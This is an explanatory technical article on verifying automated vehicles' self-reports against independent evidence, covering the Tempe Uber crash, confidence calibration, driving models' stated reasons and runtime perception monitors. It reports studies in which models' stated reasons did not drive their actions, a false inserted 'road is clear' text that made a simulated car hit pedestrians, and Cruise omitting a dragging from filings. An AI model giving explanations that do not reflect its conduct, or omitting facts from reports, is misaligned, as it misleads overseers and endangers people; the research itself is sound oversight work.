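# Checking an automated vehicle's reports about itself against independent evidence

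## What a vehicle reports and what counts as independent evidence

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and uses ADS for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system may prompt a human to take over. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to safety on its own but operates only in a limited set of conditions, and a Level 5 system does the same without those limits.

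After a crash between ordinary cars, the police can question the drivers. When an automated driving system (ADS) was driving, much of the account comes from the vehicle's computers and the company that runs it. A self-report is any statement from either source about what the vehicle perceived, what state it was in or what it did. Evidence is independent of a self-report if its errors are separate from the report's and its owner's interests are separate from the company's.

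Regulators increasingly depend on self-reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Under the text summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and keep reporting after the vehicles are in use. It must also write a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Most of the evidence in a safety case originates in the manufacturer's own vehicles.

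### One pedestrian, from sensor to plan

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, with a safety driver behind the wheel to step in if the system failed. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed almost step by step how the ADS had perceived the woman.

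The car had one lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Its perception software turned their data into a list of objects, tracked each object to calculate its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". These objects and the car's own position on a stored map made up the world model, the car's current picture of itself and its surroundings. The software then predicted where each object would go and used those predictions to plan the car's path.

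Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle. Using lidar data, it then classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds, a vehicle at 4.2 and a bicycle at 2.6, with several switches between vehicle and "other" along the way. Each change discarded the tracking history that the software used for prediction, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or, once a class had held for a moment, that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds, the ADS planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane. At 1.2 seconds, it classified the object as a bicycle fully in its path, which made that plan unworkable.

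The software then held back braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried about false alarms, and did not trust its own vehicle's report of an emergency enough to act on it at once. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Each step produces data that an investigator can read: raw sensor data, the object list, the predicted paths, the plan, and the commands to the brakes. The radar data could show that something was there at 5.6 seconds, while the object list could show only what the software classified it as. A log may also accurately record a mistaken world model. In Tempe, investigators could trace the mistake because the software logged its intermediate results and Uber supplied a playback of them on request.

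Newer designs may produce fewer readable outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a decade-long shift from separate perception and planning modules to end-to-end models, which learn to map sensor data directly to driving decisions. The model it examines has no labelled intermediate representations, so it produces no entry such as "bicycle, 2.6 seconds". *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that it is hard to find where an error began without such outputs.

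Some developers restore a kind of object list by training the network to detect objects as a side task, one of the approaches in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). The list is decent evidence of what the network could detect but weaker evidence of why the car moved as it did, because the plan may draw on other features inside the network. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo describes a middle course, in which learned numerical representations pass between the parts of its model alongside explicit objects and road features. Waymo says it uses these objects and road features for safety checks while driving, and that a separate onboard layer verifies the planned trajectories.

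### Five kinds of report

Some reports stay inside the car. A perception module attaches a confidence score to a detection, and a sensor sends a health signal indicating whether it is working. The vehicle's safety functions rely on both, for example to slow down or hand over control. In Uber's test cars, a sensor error or a problem with data recording could make the automated driving system disengage suddenly and sound an alert to the safety driver.

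An automated vehicle reports to other road users through V2X messages and lights. V2X is radio communication between vehicles, roadside equipment and other road users, and a typical message gives the sender's position, speed and heading. Brake lights and indicators are an older way to report braking and turning. The receiver has perhaps a second or two to decide whether to believe the report, and usually can't ask for more information.

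A driverless vehicle that cannot resolve a situation can send a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives advice from a distance without driving. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains that the 2021 revision added definitions for remote support. The vehicle's question is itself a report, and the assistant sees the camera views and the interpretation that the vehicle transmits. If the vehicle's world model lacks a pedestrian and the camera view is poor, the assistant may give advice without knowing the pedestrian is there.

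Investigators work from stored logs, which vary widely in scope. In the Tempe car, the automated driving system (ADS) and the fleet cameras together recorded preparation at the terminal and about 39 minutes on public roads. The car's factory-fitted Volvo modules kept between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. Regulations often refer to two kinds of recorder. The event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) logs when the ADS was on, off or issuing a takeover request.

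Finally, operators file crash reports, safety cases and periodic statistics with regulators. In the United States, the Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. European Union law on the approval of automated vehicles, as published on EUR-Lex, specifies which in-use data manufacturers must report to the authorities. The draft UN rules went further, covering events that ordinary crash statistics leave out by requiring manufacturers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Filings differ from everything else in this group because people select, word and sign them.

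### Four ways a report can be false

An honest perception error is a wrong output from equipment that is working as designed. The standard example is the Tempe crash, where the ADS logged no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB traced the error to the design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. An "all normal" health signal therefore doesn't show that the object list is correct.

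In a hardware or software fault, something has stopped working as its makers intended. For example, a knock may shift a lidar out of alignment, a camera may keep sending the same frame, or a clock may drift so that the software combines measurements from different moments. Many faults trigger a health signal, but the troublesome ones leave the data looking plausible.

In outside manipulation, someone feeds false input to the vehicle or to those who receive its reports. An attacker can broadcast counterfeit satellite-positioning signals, alter a road sign so that a classifier misreads it, or send V2X messages about a car that does not exist. The victim's hardware and software may both be working correctly when they process the false input.

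The people who pass a report on can also omit or distort information. The vehicle's data can be right and the filing wrong. After a 2023 crash in San Francisco, the robotaxi company Cruise left out of its first reports the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian. More often, information goes unreported, which need not involve any deceit. Before a fatal crash, Uber's records already contained 37 crashes and incidents with its test vehicles in autonomous mode, most of which involved another driver running into the Uber car. Arizona's authorities had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary at the time.

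These causes can combine. A company may describe a software fault as a rare perception error because that sounds less negligent. In the log, a successful attack looks very much like an unintentional error.

### Why a reference measurement is not the truth

A vehicle's report can only be shown to be false by comparing it with something else. Engineers usually call this the ground truth, but "reference measurement" is a better name, because it is accurate enough to judge the report by but still has errors of its own. It may come from people who draw boxes around objects in recorded sensor data, from precise satellite receivers on the test vehicles, or from drones and roadside cameras. Each source has weaknesses. People cannot label a pedestrian the sensor never recorded, satellite receivers that are accurate to a few centimetres in the open are less accurate beside tall buildings, and trees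 hide cars from a drone's camera.

Timing errors matter as much as position errors. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so if the vehicle's clock and the reference system's clock differ by 50 milliseconds, the positions they record for the same moment will differ by about a metre, even if both systems measured position perfectly.

Video needs the same suspicion, even though it seems to show exactly what happened. In the forward-facing recordings from Tempe, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hours in the following days and found that a person there could see considerably more than the dash-camera video shows. Anyone who assumed the footage showed what a human could see would have excused the safety driver too easily. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the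 crash or make it less severe.

A reference therefore has to be more accurate than the report under test for the quantity being checked, and testers have to know by how much. This is difficult when errors are rare. If a perception system makes a serious error once every 10,000 hours and the reference makes one every 1,000 hours, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure.

### Degrees of independence

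Checks differ in how much they share with the thing they check. The table runs from the closest relation to the most distant.

| Source of the check | Honest perception error | Hardware or software fault | Manipulation from outside | Omission or distortion by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other software on the same sensor | Misread data, but not missing data | Faults in the first program, few in the sensor | Seldom, since both programs get the same false input | No |
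| Another sensor on the same vehicle | Yes, unless conditions blind both | Yes, unless both depend on the faulty part | If the attack reaches only one sensor | No |
| Another vehicle | Where it has a view of the scene | Yes | If the attack is local to one vehicle | Only if another company owns it |
| Roadside equipment | At its own site | Yes | Unless both rely on the same forged signal | Only if the operator does not control the records |
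| A body with a different owner and different interests | Only with measurements of its own | Only with measurements of its own | Only with measurements of its own | Yes, if it can obtain the facts by another route |

A second program that analyzes the same camera images can reveal that a classifier has mistaken a cyclist for a signpost, but it cannot detect a cyclist whom glare has completely obscured. Two programs trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes.

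A second sensor can check the first using a different physical principle. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a monitor that compares a list of objects from a camera with one from a lidar. It uses the car's speed and steering angle to work out the region that matters, discards objects outside it, and signals whether the two lists agree within set limits. They tested it only on a model car in a laboratory. When the lists disagree, a monitor of this sort cannot by itself identify which one is wrong.

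How much a second channel adds depends on what it shares with the first. Suppose each channel misses a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both channels miss in the same hour about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour). If instead one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects both channels, such as dense spray or a fault in a shared computer, joint misses happen about once in a million hours (10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour), a hundred times as often. Such common-cause failures limit most claims of redundancy.

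The Tempe car had a second channel of this kind, but Uber had switched it off. Volvo's factory emergency braking used its own radar and camera. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. Both companies had judged the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars, though separate, used the same frequencies and each was likely to misread the other's signals.

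A second vehicle views the scene from a different position, which helps most with objects hidden from the first. If both belong to the same fleet, though, they probably run the same software, and the same company holds both logs. Roadside equipment has a fixed, surveyed position, and a road authority can own it, but it covers only the stretch of road where it is installed.

Independence of ownership and independence of engineering do not substitute for each other. An auditor has no stake in the operator's reputation, but one who reads only the operator's logs would mistake a woman on foot for a bicycle, just as the software did. Conversely, an operator can run six kinds of sensor and still leave a sentence out of a filing. A school district's cameras, like those that filmed Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, are independent in both ways, but only for the one behaviour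 they record.

In Tempe, the NTSB had independent evidence for some questions but not others. Its investigators compared Uber's logs with data from the Volvo modules and found that the overlapping data on the car's motion agreed. They used phone records to establish that the safety driver had been streaming a television show. They had no comparable outside source for what the ADS had perceived from second to second. The Volvo module that would have recorded the activity of the factory safety systems had no data on them because those systems were off.

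## Confidence scores and stated reasons

Uber's logs showed the Tempe investigators how the ADS had classified the woman, but not how far to trust each classification. A confidence score, generally a number between 0 and 1, is meant to indicate how far to trust an output. Some newer driving models also output a sentence giving a reason for the planned manoeuvre. Neither scores nor reasons are independent evidence of the vehicle's reliability, because they come from the same network as the outputs they describe and are held by the same company.

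### What a confidence score means

A camera-based detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a score. Training pushes the score up for right answers and down for wrong ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Testers normally count a detection as correct if the class is right and the box overlaps enough with one that a person drew, so labelling mistakes also affect the calibration figure.

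The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort all N detections into bins by score. For each bin b they take the number of detections (n_b), the average score (confidence_b) and the share of correct detections (accuracy_b), and compute:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections. It gives 600 of them a score of 0.95, and 90% of those are correct. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.70, and 60% of those are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the scores differ from the actual accuracy by seven percentage points on average.

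Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a detector is overconfident or underconfident. This detector is overconfident, but one that was right 100% and 80% of the time at the same scores would also have an ECE of 0.07. An overconfident detector may make the car brake for shadows, while an underconfident one may give a real pedestrian a score so low that the software discards the detection. Averaging can also hide errors concentrated in one group. For example, ten of the 60 errors in the upper bin could concern a single group of 20 pedestrians at night. Detections in that group with a score of 0.95 would be right only half the time, but the ECE would be the same.

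The ECE does not count missed objects, because they have no score. If the same scenes contained another 200 pedestrians that the detector never boxed, the ECE would still be 0.07. A detector that finds only the easy objects can therefore have a low ECE. The ECE also depends on the cut-off score below which the software discards boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests 3D detectors on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, and averages its calibration errors over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60.

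*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured ECE in clear weather, rain, fog, snow and darkness. The YOLO detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass, never exceeded 0.03. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, had an ECE of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. The study concludes that confidence becomes less reliable as conditions move away from the training data. Its figures support this for Faster R-CNN but not for YOLO, and most of Faster R-CNN's error was already present in clear weather. The YOLO result is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation leaves out any extra objects that a detector misses in the rain.

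Missed objects seem to be the main problem when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Oksuz and colleagues trained a version of Faster R-CNN on one set of street images and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. It also reports that Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's scores on foggy city scenes with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. The corrected scores matched the detector's accuracy more closely, but the fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate. Both teams chose their cut-offs using data from the training conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new ones.

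Correcting confidence scores for a new place or season also requires labelled examples from it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that the common correction methods assume the validation data and the new data come from the same distribution. An operator can collect such examples before it opens service in a city, but a car that drives into unexpected fog has no labelled examples from those conditions.

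### Unfamiliar objects

A detector assigns each object it finds to one of a fixed list of classes. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) reports that when an object outside the list appears, the detector may miss it or may label it as a familiar class with an overconfident score. Good calibration does not prevent this, because it was not measured on such objects. Researchers have therefore developed out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data with a separate signal.

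Many of these methods work on single pixels or lidar points. A simple one, MaxLogit, takes the network's raw scores for all the known classes and flags the pixel or point if the highest score is low. Others train on artificial examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses objects cut out of everyday photographs and pasted into street scenes at random sizes and places. Pixel methods give every part of the image a value, so unlike confidence scores, they can flag an object that has no box.

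Methods that flag unfamiliar objects also raise false alarms. A standard measure is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate. Testers lower the threshold until the method catches 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then measure the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. In a two-megapixel image, a rate of 1% would mean about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows MaxLogit and another baseline flagging tree trunks in a forest. The paper's own method picked out armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats with fewer such errors. An operator whose cars braked for tree trunks would probably weaken the monitor or switch it off, much as Uber delayed emergency braking in Tempe to avoid false alarms.

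Some unfamiliar objects also closely resemble familiar ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, grades unknown objects as near, far or farther in meaning from the known classes, and separately counts those a detector misses and those it mistakes for a known class. The woman walking a bicycle across the road in Tempe would presumably be a near case. Pedestrians and bicycles are both common in training data and only the combination is rare, so an unfamiliarity score might well have stayed low.

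### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a range that contains the truth at a guaranteed rate. Suppose an engineer wants to know how far off a detector's distance estimates may be, and records its error on each of 999 labelled objects that were not used in training. For 90% coverage, she sorts the errors and takes the 900th smallest, say 0.4 metres. The vehicle then reports every distance as the estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres. In general, with n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate α, she takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the range contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α.

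The argument does not depend on how the detector works. If the next object comes from the same source as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 900. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the examples arrive carries no information. Fog violates the condition by making errors larger, so the next error lands near the top of the ranking more often and coverage falls below 90%, while the vehicle still reports plus or minus 0.4 metres. A new city can have the same effect if its streets are harder to interpret than those in the calibration set.

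Even where the condition holds, the 90% is an average. Coverage could be 95% for cars and 60% for children if children are rare. An object that the detector missed has no range, just as it has no score, because a range is built around an estimate.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports two tests on predicted paths, both with a coverage target of 90%. In the first, the researchers trained a model on four pedestrian scenes and tested it on a fifth. They did this with each of the five scenes held out in turn, and coverage averaged 90.9%. However, they calibrated on half of the test data from the held-out scene, so the test did not show whether the calibration would hold in a new place. In the second, on nuScenes, they calibrated on traffic slower than 5 metres per second and tested on faster traffic, where coverage rose to 99.8%.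 The paper presents this as robustness to a changed distribution, but it also explains that the faster vehicles were easier to predict, so ranges calibrated on slow traffic were too wide for them. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow would probably have made the ranges too narrow, which is the more dangerous error.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) is more cautious. The researchers trained a detector on one driving dataset, BDD, and tested it on another, CODA. They say that changes in weather, lighting and sensors can violate the assumption, and they regard the CODA results as an example of the consequences.

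*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a weighted version of conformal prediction that partly corrects for a change in conditions. Each calibration example x counts in proportion to w(x) = dP_test(x)/dP(x), which is how many times as common such an input is in the new conditions as in the old. If a new city has twice the share of cyclists, the engineer gives each cyclist in her calibration set twice the weight. This works if the weights are right and the relation between input and truth hasn't changed. Weighting can't correct for fog if the calibration set contains none. Another version gives more weight to recent errors, which helps with gradual change but requires someone to keep measuring errors on the road against a reference.

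### How a driving model comes to state a reason

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model for driving. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, then generates a short text linking a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. It then outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA presents the text as a way to make the model easier to interpret and to allow safety checks while driving.

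Observers wrote the text in the training data. Annotators watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what might matter, then watched the next six seconds to see what the car did, and wrote a sentence connecting those factors to the car's action. NVIDIA also had large models such as GPT-5 label clips in a similar way, and the resulting dataset has 700,000 video segments. A network trained on this data learns to produce what a sensible observer would write about a stretch of driving, which may well be right even though the observer didn't make the decision.

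NVIDIA then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. For one part of the reward, a rule-based program works out the manoeuvre from the path and compares it with the text. The model gets 1 if they agree in both speed and steering and 0 if not. NVIDIA reports a 37% improvement in consistency from this stage. However, a model can earn this reward without using the text to produce the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that produces the path has direct access to the images and motion history as well as to the reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that in some designs the text and path come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text.

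A car might stop at a red light with a pedestrian on the crosswalk and give the pedestrian as its reason. This reason is consistent with both the scene and the car's action. But if the car would have stopped for the red light anyway, and would have driven on had the light been green with the pedestrian still there, the pedestrian didn't cause the stop. This matters to an investigator or a regulator because the car may not stop for the next pedestrian if the light is green.

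### Changing the reason or the scene

Researchers test for causation by changing one thing and running the model again. They can keep the images, replace the text with one that has a different meaning, and see whether the path changes. Or they can erase the pedestrian from the images and let the model generate a new text and path. Both tests need controls, since a network may react to any disturbance. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, subtract the effect of a paraphrase and divide the remainder by the effect of blanking the cameras. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, inserted each model's own text in the same way as the false texts. The path did not change at all, which rules out the insertion itself as the cause of any change seen with false text.

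Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found the most complete separation between a model's stated reasoning and its planned path. They trained driving models on about 50,000 samples of real driving, leaving out different kinds of information. A model that reasoned before planning scored 92.6 out of 100 for its paths over three seconds, and so did a model trained without reasoning. A model with neither reasoning nor cameras scored 92.9. When the team withheld the text input about the car's speed, past motion and route, the reasoning model's score fell to 54.6. Replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene left the score at 92.4. These models had evidently learned to extrapolate from the car's own motion. But since a model without cameras can do well on the benchmark, the benchmark contains few moments in which a reason could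 have made a difference.

Using a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs found that a driving model's stated intention can match its action even when the meaning of the text has no effect on that action. In a model called ORION, the stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down agreed with the action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and distance. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it on an empty road, which shortened the predicted path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

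The result for Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, was nearly the opposite. Agreement between its text and actions was often poor. It dropped to 13% at medium range from a stopped car, mainly because the vehicle had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for slowing. Yet the meaning of the text clearly affected the vehicle's path. Inserted text about a car ahead shortened the path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. Over 5.9 seconds of simulated driving, the text about an imaginary car reduced the distance travelled by 20 metres.

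That influence can be dangerous. When the team inserted text saying the road was clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian standing near the curb in all four trials and one in the centre of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car was in the lane. The unaltered model stopped in all three settings. A stated reason that affects the car's driving is a better explanation of it, but an error in that reason can also affect braking. Nguyen and colleagues caution that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real footage and that simulated images probably weaken its vision, so the measured effects are upper bounds.

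The influence is smaller on real footage. Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning had an average effect of about 3%, while deleting the text or replacing it with dots had an effect of nearly 16%. When the team erased the object named in the reason from the images, the new texts no longer mentioned it, which is encouraging, but the new paths did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre.

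The same study checked whether cars went the way their texts indicated. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. As with ORION, the path matched the text well, but there was little sign that the text's meaning influenced the path. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Some of those mismatches may come from judging direction by the side on which the path ended, because a car that moves left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right.

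In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked by hand whether Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its stated reasons in scenes reconstructed from real drives. They first excluded reasons that were false, unsafe or illogical. The path did not match 26 of the remaining 100 reasons, which is still a lot for a model whose training rewarded consistency.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models understand causes. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which visible things affect the car now, which could soon affect it and which are irrelevant. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, against 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which shares that model's language backbone, got 36.9%. The team marked unparseable answers wrong, so part of that drop may reflect lost fluency in answering questions. Across the 13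 models, accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the accuracy of the planned path (r = −0.1). In one scene, swapping the reasoning text left Alpamayo 1.5's path unchanged. A single scene can't outweigh the larger experiments, but it fits the finding that the text's influence varies with what the cameras show.

### Uses for an unreliable explanation

A mismatch between a vehicle's stated reason and its path can serve as a warning, whichever is wrong. In Yu and colleagues' study, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). Their best automatic check compares the path with the lane it follows, so that an ordinary bend doesn't look like a lane change. It caught most of the unsafe mismatches, though false alarms were common. Both rates are based on only nine unsafe paths, and the team chose scenes for variety, so the rates don't apply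 to ordinary traffic.

A sudden change in the stated reason may be another warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) applied eight kinds of sensor disturbance to 1,996 clips and ran Alpamayo-R1 on each. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the reason changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. The researchers suggest using such changes as an alarm, but they had the undisturbed clips for comparison, which a car in real fog would not have.

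Stated reasons also contain claims about the world that others can check. Of the 150 reasons Yu and colleagues examined, 50 were unreliable, and 43 of those cited something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, and reasons for changing lanes in only 16 of 42. A roadside camera or a second sensor could refute a claim about a red light or a lead vehicle, which would expose a perception error even if the stated reason had no influence on the vehicle's path.

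After a crash, the log reliably shows what reason the model gave at that moment, but that reason is weak evidence of why the car moved as it did. An investigator could learn more by repeating the experiments above with the recorded images and motion history from the crash, removing the object or replacing the stated reason to see whether the car would still have taken the same path. This would require the exact version of the model and its complete inputs, which the company whose conduct is in question normally holds.

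## Monitors inside the vehicle

A runtime monitor checks another component's output while the vehicle is driving. Unlike a confidence score or a stated reason, it can draw on evidence that component did not use, such as a second sensor, the previous frame or a map. It has no reference measurement to compare the output with, because nobody labels the scene during the drive.

Boggs and colleagues studied nearly 160,000 disengagements, cases where automated driving ended during testing. According to Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, that study traced 21% of them directly to perception, mostly to errors in detecting objects. They count another 53% as indirect effects of perception, but this group seems to include planning and control failures too.

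### Consistency tests

The simplest test checks whether a value is possible. If a motion sensor reports an acceleration that no car could produce, the reading is wrong whatever the other sensors show.

Other tests compare two modules that should agree. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) gives the example of a camera and a lidar that each produce a list of obstacles. The test has to allow for legitimate differences, since the lidar may detect a car to the left, outside the camera's view. A designer may also have the test ignore a low-confidence camera detection that the lidar doesn't confirm. That reduces false alarms, but it also means that errors in the confidence score can affect the monitor's results.

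In many vehicles, a fusion module combines several inputs into one estimate. It can then compare each input with that estimate, which may show, for example, that a speed calculated from camera images has drifted from the other inputs.

Tests over time check whether successive readings are physically possible. A car at 45 mph covers about 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if two satellite positions taken a tenth of a second apart differ by 10 metres, at least one is wrong. These tests catch sudden jumps but miss a camera that keeps sending the same frame, because the picture doesn't change.

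In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), Hu, at General Motors, tested camera images for too little variation. The average squared difference between two consecutive frames is zero if the camera has frozen. The variance across a single image is zero if the data is missing and the software has filled the gap with black. Hu also timed the processing of each frame to detect delays. These tests don't need a second sensor, but they can't detect a wrong output from software that is running normally.

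To check for wrong answers, Hu compares the detector's boxes with a list of reference objects. Each reference object's score is the overlap between its box and a detected box, multiplied by the similarity of their classes. If the detector labels a car as a truck, with an overlap of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9, the car scores 0.72. In Hu's example table, a bicycle and an adult have a similarity of 0, so if a reference had listed the woman in Tempe as an adult, the label "bicycle" would have scored 0, the same as no detection.

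The references can come from other sensors, other vehicles or a shared world model. Hu treats them as true in the calculation and warns that a wrong reference produces a wrong diagnosis.

Checking detections against a map carries that risk. Antonante and colleagues suggest testing whether a detected pedestrian is in a sensible place, such as on a sidewalk rather than in the middle of a highway. This test would remove some false detections, but it would also have cast doubt on a correct detection of the woman in Tempe. Maps are safer for checking fixed objects. If the lidar records no wall where the map shows a building, either the lidar or the car's estimate of its position is probably wrong.

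Designers also have to decide how closely two object lists must agree. Aslam and colleagues set the tolerances of their camera and lidar monitor through a hazard analysis. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because the two sensors run at different rates and their lists describe slightly different moments. A second monitor in their design checks whether the current situation resembles those the developers considered. This could help in unusual weather, when agreement between two sensors may be weaker evidence than it was in testing.

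### Locating the faulty module

A failed comparison shows that something is wrong but doesn't always identify the fault. To work out when it does, Antonante and colleagues adapt a method that computer engineers have studied since the late 1960s for finding faulty processors.

One monitoring method represents the perception system as a graph. Each module is a point, and each test is an arrow from the testing module to the tested one. A test returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail. The method assumes that a healthy module's tests are always correct, while a faulty module's tests may return either result. A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most κ modules are faulty.

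With n modules, a graph is κ-diagnosable if and only if it meets these conditions:

- κ ≤ (n − 1)/2, so healthy modules outnumber faulty ones.
- At least κ other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, any group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The last condition rules out graphs that split into clusters whose members mainly test one another, because the modules in a faulty cluster could all pass one another's tests. The conditions depend only on the modules and the tests between them, so designers can check these conditions before a car is built.

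With only a camera and a lidar, n = 2 and κ can't exceed 1/2, so the graph can't identify even one fault. If the lidar reports an object in the lane and the camera reports none, either could be wrong.

Adding a radar that covers the same lane can show which sensor is faulty. If at most one sensor is faulty, and a faulty sensor disagrees with the healthy ones, each possible fault produces a different pattern of disagreement.

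| Faulty sensor | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

The guarantee holds only if no more than one module is faulty at a time. If the camera and the radar both miss a truck that the lidar detects, the results match the row for a faulty lidar, and a monitor relying on the table would discard the only correct report. The graph contains no information about how likely modules are to fail together.

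Antonante and colleagues also connect graphs from successive moments, using tests that compare a module's current output with its own or another module's output from a moment earlier. Their object-detection graph has four modules: camera, lidar, radar and fusion. It can identify one fault at a single moment and two over two moments. However, the method counts each module once per moment, so a camera that misses a truck at both moments counts as two faults, which is the limit. The longer window therefore gives more protection against brief faults than against lasting ones.

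### The overturned truck

The researchers built a monitor called PerSyS on this theory. They first tested it on random graphs of 15 modules, using 100 graphs for each number of faults. In each graph, up to five faults could be identified. PerSyS found every faulty module when there were five or fewer. With more than five, it still detected that something was wrong, but it identified the faulty modules less accurately as the number of faults grew. The calculation took under 5 milliseconds for graphs of up to 25 modules, which is fast enough for a moving car.

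They then connected PerSyS to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The scenario copied a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit an overturned truck. They ran it ten times in each of four conditions: clear daylight, night, rain with fog, and traffic. The truck lay in the car's lane in half the runs. Apollo failed to detect it in 70% of cases, and the car crashed 14 times.

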